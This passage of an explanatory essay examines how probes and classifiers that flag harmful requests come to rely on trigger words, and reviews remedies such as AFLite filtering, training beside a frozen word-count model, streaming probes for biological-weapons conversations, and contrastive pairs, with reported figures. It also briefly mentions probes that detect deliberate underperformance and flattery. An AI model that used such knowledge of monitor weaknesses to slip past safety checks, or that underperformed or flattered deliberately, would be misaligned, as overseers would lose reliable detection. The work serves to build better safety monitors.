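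Even if word pairs are balanced too, triples can still act as shortcuts, and balancing quickly becomes harder because most pairs occur in only one prompt. Balancing words also leaves sentence form, length and punctuation unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that probes learn instructional patterns as well as trigger words, so a probe trained on a collection with balanced trigger words could still recognise AdvBench prompts because they are phrased as commands.

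### Filtering out the prompts that simple classifiers get right

Balancing by hand requires a list of suspicious terms. AFLite (short for lightweight adversarial filtering) does without one by deleting the examples that simple classifiers find easiest. Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced it in *WinoGrande* (2019), a collection of commonsense puzzles, and Le Bras and colleagues studied it in more detail. The procedure is:

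1. Turn every example into a vector. Both teams trained a language model on a small part of the data, used it to compute vectors for the rest, and discarded that part. For WinoGrande, this took 6,000 of 53,000 examples.
2. Draw a random training set of t examples, fit a linear classifier to their vectors, and predict the labels of all the other examples. Repeat this m times.
3. Compute each example's predictability score, the share of its predictions that were correct.
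4. Delete the k examples with the highest scores, but none that scores below a cutoff τ.
5. Start again from step 2 with the remaining examples. Stop when fewer than k examples reach the cutoff, or when the collection has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

For SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Le Bras and colleagues used 64 random training sets of 50,000 examples, deleted up to 10,000 examples per round and set τ to 0.75. For their synthetic data, they used 128 training sets of 100 examples and deleted one example at a time, and these settings are a better guide for a collection of 1,000 prompts.

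In the example collection, classifiers would label the 38 harmful "hack" prompts correctly almost every time, so these would be among the first deleted. They would usually mislabel the two benign ones, so those would stay. Recomputing the scores after each deletion matters because removing harmful examples changes what "hack" predicts. If one round deleted all 38, "hack" would become a sign of harmlessness. On SNLI, a language model reached 72.1% accuracy on data filtered with one model in one round, compared with 62.6% on data filtered with the full procedure.

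#### What the filter removes

Le Bras and colleagues tested filtering on synthetic data with two classes arranged in concentric circles, which a straight line can't separate. They gave 75% of the points an extra feature that revealed the class. Filtering removed this shortcut and kept most of the real pattern. In the version with the widest gap between the circles, it cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, but a nonlinear classifier's only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

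This case favours AFLite, because its linear classifiers could learn the shortcut but not the real pattern. With harmful requests, whether this holds depends on the vectors. If they are activations, AFLite's classifiers are probes, and the filter deletes prompts whose harmfulness a probe can detect as well as those it identifies by their wording. TF-IDF vectors are safer because they contain only the wording, and they also make the first step unnecessary.

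On SNLI, filtering at the strictest setting reduced the training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000.

| SNLI accuracy | All data | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a language model | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, given only the second sentence | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The drop in human performance shows that the filter also deleted examples that were easy for good reasons. It probably kept a larger share of ambiguous or wrongly labelled examples, since wrong labels are hard to predict.

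A milder filter that kept 182,000 examples improved transfer. On HANS, a test set built to defeat shortcuts based on shared words and syntax, accuracy on the three kinds of item rose from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%. Changes on other test sets were small, with some gains and some losses. In image classification, training on filtered data gave 10.4% accuracy on a set of difficult images, compared with 8.5% for a random sample of equal size. Training on the full data gave 20.6%, so the loss from discarding data can outweigh the gain from removing the shortcut.

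Word counts correctly classify almost every prompt in AdvBench and Alpaca, so almost every prompt would exceed the cutoff and the filter would delete prompts until only the minimum number remained. Deletion also can't supply the benign prompts about hacking that Alpaca lacks.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a paper on reasoning about the order of events, uses a simpler variant. It fits 20 logistic regressions on random subsets and deletes every example that they label correctly more than 80% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues did something similar for their 2025 probes, removing training texts dominated by telltale words. Any such filter guarantees a low word-count score, so a classifier on features that the filter didn't use, such as character sequences or length, is a more independent check.

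### Training beside a frozen word-count model

Instead of deleting the easy prompts, a researcher can keep them all and make the probe learn only what word counts miss. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer developed this approach in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019). The first step is to fit a word-count classifier and freeze it. The probe then trains on the sum of the two scores:

loss = Σ ln(1 + e^(−y·(s_words + s_probe)))

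The label y is +1 or −1, as before. Training changes only the probe's weights, and afterward the researcher discards the word-count classifier and uses s_probe alone.

The "hack" example shows why this works. Suppose the word-count classifier relies on "hack" alone and gives each of the 40 prompts odds of 19 to 1 of being harmful, so s_words = ln 19 = 2.94. The probe's score starts at zero, so each prompt initially pushes it toward the correct label with a strength equal to the probability that the word-count classifier assigns to the wrong label. This is 0.05 for each of the 38 harmful prompts and 0.95 for each of the two benign ones. The total push is 38 × 0.05 = 1.9 toward harmful and 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 toward benign. These cancel, so the presence of "hack" alone does not push the probe's score in either direction.

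The initial effect is the same as weighting the benign prompts 19 times as heavily, but it covers the whole vocabulary at once. A logistic regression fitted without shrinkage balances these forces for every term it counts, including any word pairs. With shrinkage, the balance is only approximate.

The method breaks down if the word-count classifier is too good. If it gives every harmful prompt a score of 5, the gradient on the probe's score has size 0.007 for each one, instead of 0.5 without the word-count classifier. The probe then learns almost entirely from the few prompts that word counts get wrong, some of which may be mislabelled. As in the regression that combines the two scores, each word-count score should come from a classifier that didn't train on that prompt.

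Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer's preferred version multiplies s_words by a factor that the model learns for each example, so it can ignore the word counts where they don't help.

### What happened on toxic tweets

The evidence closest to harmful requests comes from Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. They applied filtering and training alongside a word-count model to 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them toxic. They tracked three groups of words: neutral mentions of minority identities such as "gay" and "Muslim", slurs and similar terms, and swear words.

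The classifier was RoBERTa, trained on all the data or on a third of it. Besides AFLite, Zhou and colleagues tried data maps, which sort examples by how confident a model is in the correct label over the course of training. Confidence stays low for "hard" examples and high for "easy" ones. The second column gives the correlation between swearing and the toxic label in the training data.

| Training method | Correlation | Accuracy | False positives, swear words | False positives, neutral identity words |
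|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.67 | 94.2% | 64.7% | 10.2% |
| Random third | 0.67 | 94.1% | 67.2% | 9.3% |
| AFLite third | 0.60 | 93.9% | 68.0% | 11.3% |
| Hard third | 0.58 | 94.5% | 62.0% | 6.3% |
| Easy third | 0.77 | 94.0% | 60.3% | 5.9% |
| All data, beside a word-count model | 0.67 | 90.4% | 44.6% | 11.2% |

AFLite weakened the correlation a little, but the resulting classifier flagged harmless swearing as often as one trained on a random third of the data. The easy third had the strongest correlation, but a classifier trained on it gave fewer false positives than one trained on the full data. A collection's word statistics therefore poorly predict how a classifier trained on it will behave, so a repair needs testing on the classifier itself.

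Training alongside a model that counted all three groups of words cut false positives on swearing from 65% to 45%, but lowered accuracy by about four points. Some loss is expected on a test set with the same correlations, because some of the accuracy had come from the words. When Zhou and colleagues added the word-count model back after training, accuracy became competitive again, and this is a reasonable option for a monitor. The method also needs a word model with some predictive power. Zhou and colleagues considered models that counted only neutral identity words or only slurs too weak to use, at 63% and 67% accuracy respectively.

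The results for slurs are inconclusive. The false-positive rates change in increments consistent with a group of only about 14 non-toxic tweets, so the apparent improvement from 86% to 71% may come from two tweets being classified differently.

Zhou and colleagues had more success changing labels to weaken a different shortcut, the link between African American English and the toxic label. They had GPT-3 rewrite toxic-labelled tweets in that dialect into white-aligned English, and relabelled a tweet as harmless if a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. False positives on tweets in the dialect fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, the lowest rate of any method, while F1 fell by less than a point. When the researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand, they agreed with 84% of them on average. They warn against using the automatic version in practice, but a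 small collection can be relabelled by hand. Rereading all 40 "hack" prompts takes a few minutes, and if eight of the 38 labelled harmful turn out to be harmless, the split becomes 30 harmful to 10 harmless.

### Requiring evidence from more of the text

The methods so far change the training data or the loss on each prompt, whereas He and colleagues change how a probe combines its scores across tokens. They study streaming probes, which score a conversation while the model is still writing, and focus on biological and chemical weapons. An earlier streaming probe still raised false alarms on technical terms after training on plenty of benign biology and chemistry text. He and colleagues conclude that adding benign data isn't enough, because the usual way of combining token scores lets a few high scores decide the outcome.

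Their probe scores each token and averages the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. The conversation's score is the mean of the eight highest averages. Training penalizes benign conversations whose averages vary a lot, which discourages isolated spikes on words like "Ebola". This penalty doesn't apply to harmful conversations, because the evidence of harm may be scattered through them.

The eight 16-token windows with the highest averages can all come from the same part of the text, spanning as few as 23 tokens. The windows overlap, and a single token belongs to 16 of them, so one very high token score can raise all eight averages.

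Even so, the change raised AUROC from 0.974 to 0.982 on biological conversations with Llama-3.1-8B. He et al. also report that AUROC restricted to false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale, rose from 0.654 to 0.822. Most of that gain (to 0.788) came from averaging the top eight windows, before the variance penalty. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detection rate rose by 35.55%, probably meaning percentage points.

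#### False positives on benign text with alarming terms

He and colleagues tested the remaining dependence on keywords. They combined 64 biological terms with 12 harmless settings, such as crossword clues, typo corrections and code comments, and had a language model write a prompt for each combination. A second model rated how suspicious each prompt was, and they kept the 448 it rated clearly innocent. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary biological test sets. The new probe beat the earlier streaming probe by only 0.015 AUROC on Llama and 0.027 on Qwen, and another probe did better than the new one on both models. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier dropped by a similar amount, so the problem isn't confined to small probes.

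Some of the improvement is unrelated to keywords. On Llama, the low-false-positive score rose by 0.041 with WildChat's chemistry questions as the benign prompts and by 0.039 with random WildChat prompts. On Gemma, the gains were 0.044 and 0.005 respectively, which fits the keyword explanation much better.

Results on individual conversations were also mixed. The new probe did not flag a novelist's question about whether "Neo-Ebola" was too obvious a name for a fictional disease, which the earlier streaming probe had flagged. Most probes still flagged players asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a video game about spreading a disease. He and colleagues acknowledge that long professional conversations full of technical terms remain difficult.

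The method is of little use for a collection like AdvBench, because many of its prompts are shorter than one 16-token window. The biological and chemical conversations averaged about 3,000 tokens. On conversations of about 300 tokens, the gain over the earlier streaming probe fell to between 0.003 and 0.011.

Another option is to filter out the tokens that reveal the behaviour a probe is meant to detect, such as system prompts or written reasoning. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, this lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38 on tests of deliberate underperformance, flattery and bias. For harmful requests, ignoring the activation at "hack" would be an incomplete fix, because attention carries information about the word to later tokens.

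### Training on pairs

*The Illusion of Intent*, the abstract that reported a collapse in AUROC after word removal, also proposes a remedy called Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains a probe on pairs of prompts instead of separate examples. The abstract reports a substantial improvement over standard probes on pairs with the same vocabulary, but gives no figures and describes the test as a preliminary pilot.

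Training on pairs of harmful and benign prompts can reduce a probe's reliance on words that both prompts share. One common version, which may differ from the one in the abstract, uses the loss ln(1 + e^(−(s_harmful − s_benign))), where s is the probe's score for a prompt. For a linear probe with weights w, s_harmful − s_benign equals w·(x_harmful − x_benign), where x is a prompt's activation, so anything that contributes equally to both activations cancels. If both prompts contain "hack" in a similar context, responding to the word does little to reduce the loss.

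Existing collections rarely contain such pairs. The example collection has only two benign "hack" prompts, so 38 harmful ones would have to share two partners, which makes this approach as fragile as weighting. This kind of loss also teaches the probe only to rank the two prompts within a pair. As with Schwarz's matched pairs, ranking well within pairs doesn't guarantee a threshold that works across topics, so the probe would still need training or calibration on unpaired prompts.

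### Whether to balance at all

Gardner and colleagues, who hold that no single word should predict the label, also explain why collections drift from this ideal. In their model, a writer starts from a balanced supply of examples and rejects some of those where a word appears with the "wrong" label. If the writer rejects a share r of them, the share of the remaining examples with the "right" label is

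p = 1 / (2 − r)

For "hack", p = 0.95 gives r = 0.95, as if the collectors had discarded 95% of the benign prompts about hacking they found. For "write", r is 0.46. The formula doesn't include the size of the collection, so gathering ten times as many prompts in the same way would leave "hack" at 95%. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model approximates the result, not that people really work like this.

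Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that balancing can achieve this ideal. If only single words are balanced, word pairs can still predict the label, and balancing larger combinations eventually leaves nothing to learn. Their second example is a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one input is 1. Neither input predicts the answer alone, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs means adding every combination with the opposite label, which removes all the information. Fully balancing a dataset of harmful requests would likewise mean including every request twice, once labelled harmful and once labelled benign. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove every spurious correlation and keep enough signal.

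Not every predictive phrase in a harmful-request dataset is spurious. XSTest uses "kill" in both safe and unsafe prompts, but "kill a person" should still predict harm. A dataset builder can therefore balance "kill", "write" and final punctuation across the two classes without balancing the phrases that name the harmful act.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that full balancing is undesirable because it would prevent a model from learning the default assumptions readers rely on when context is missing, such as that people are happy to receive gifts. They accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation.

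Their argument supports keeping the defaults of real use. At the rate assumed earlier for real traffic, only about 2% of requests containing "hack" are harmful, compared with 95% in the example collection, so the sensible default for the word alone is that the request is harmless. Balancing the collection therefore loses no useful default. Someone building a monitor can balance the training prompts, then set the threshold on real traffic. Gardner and colleagues' ideal is better suited to test sets meant to show whether a probe detects anything beyond individual words.
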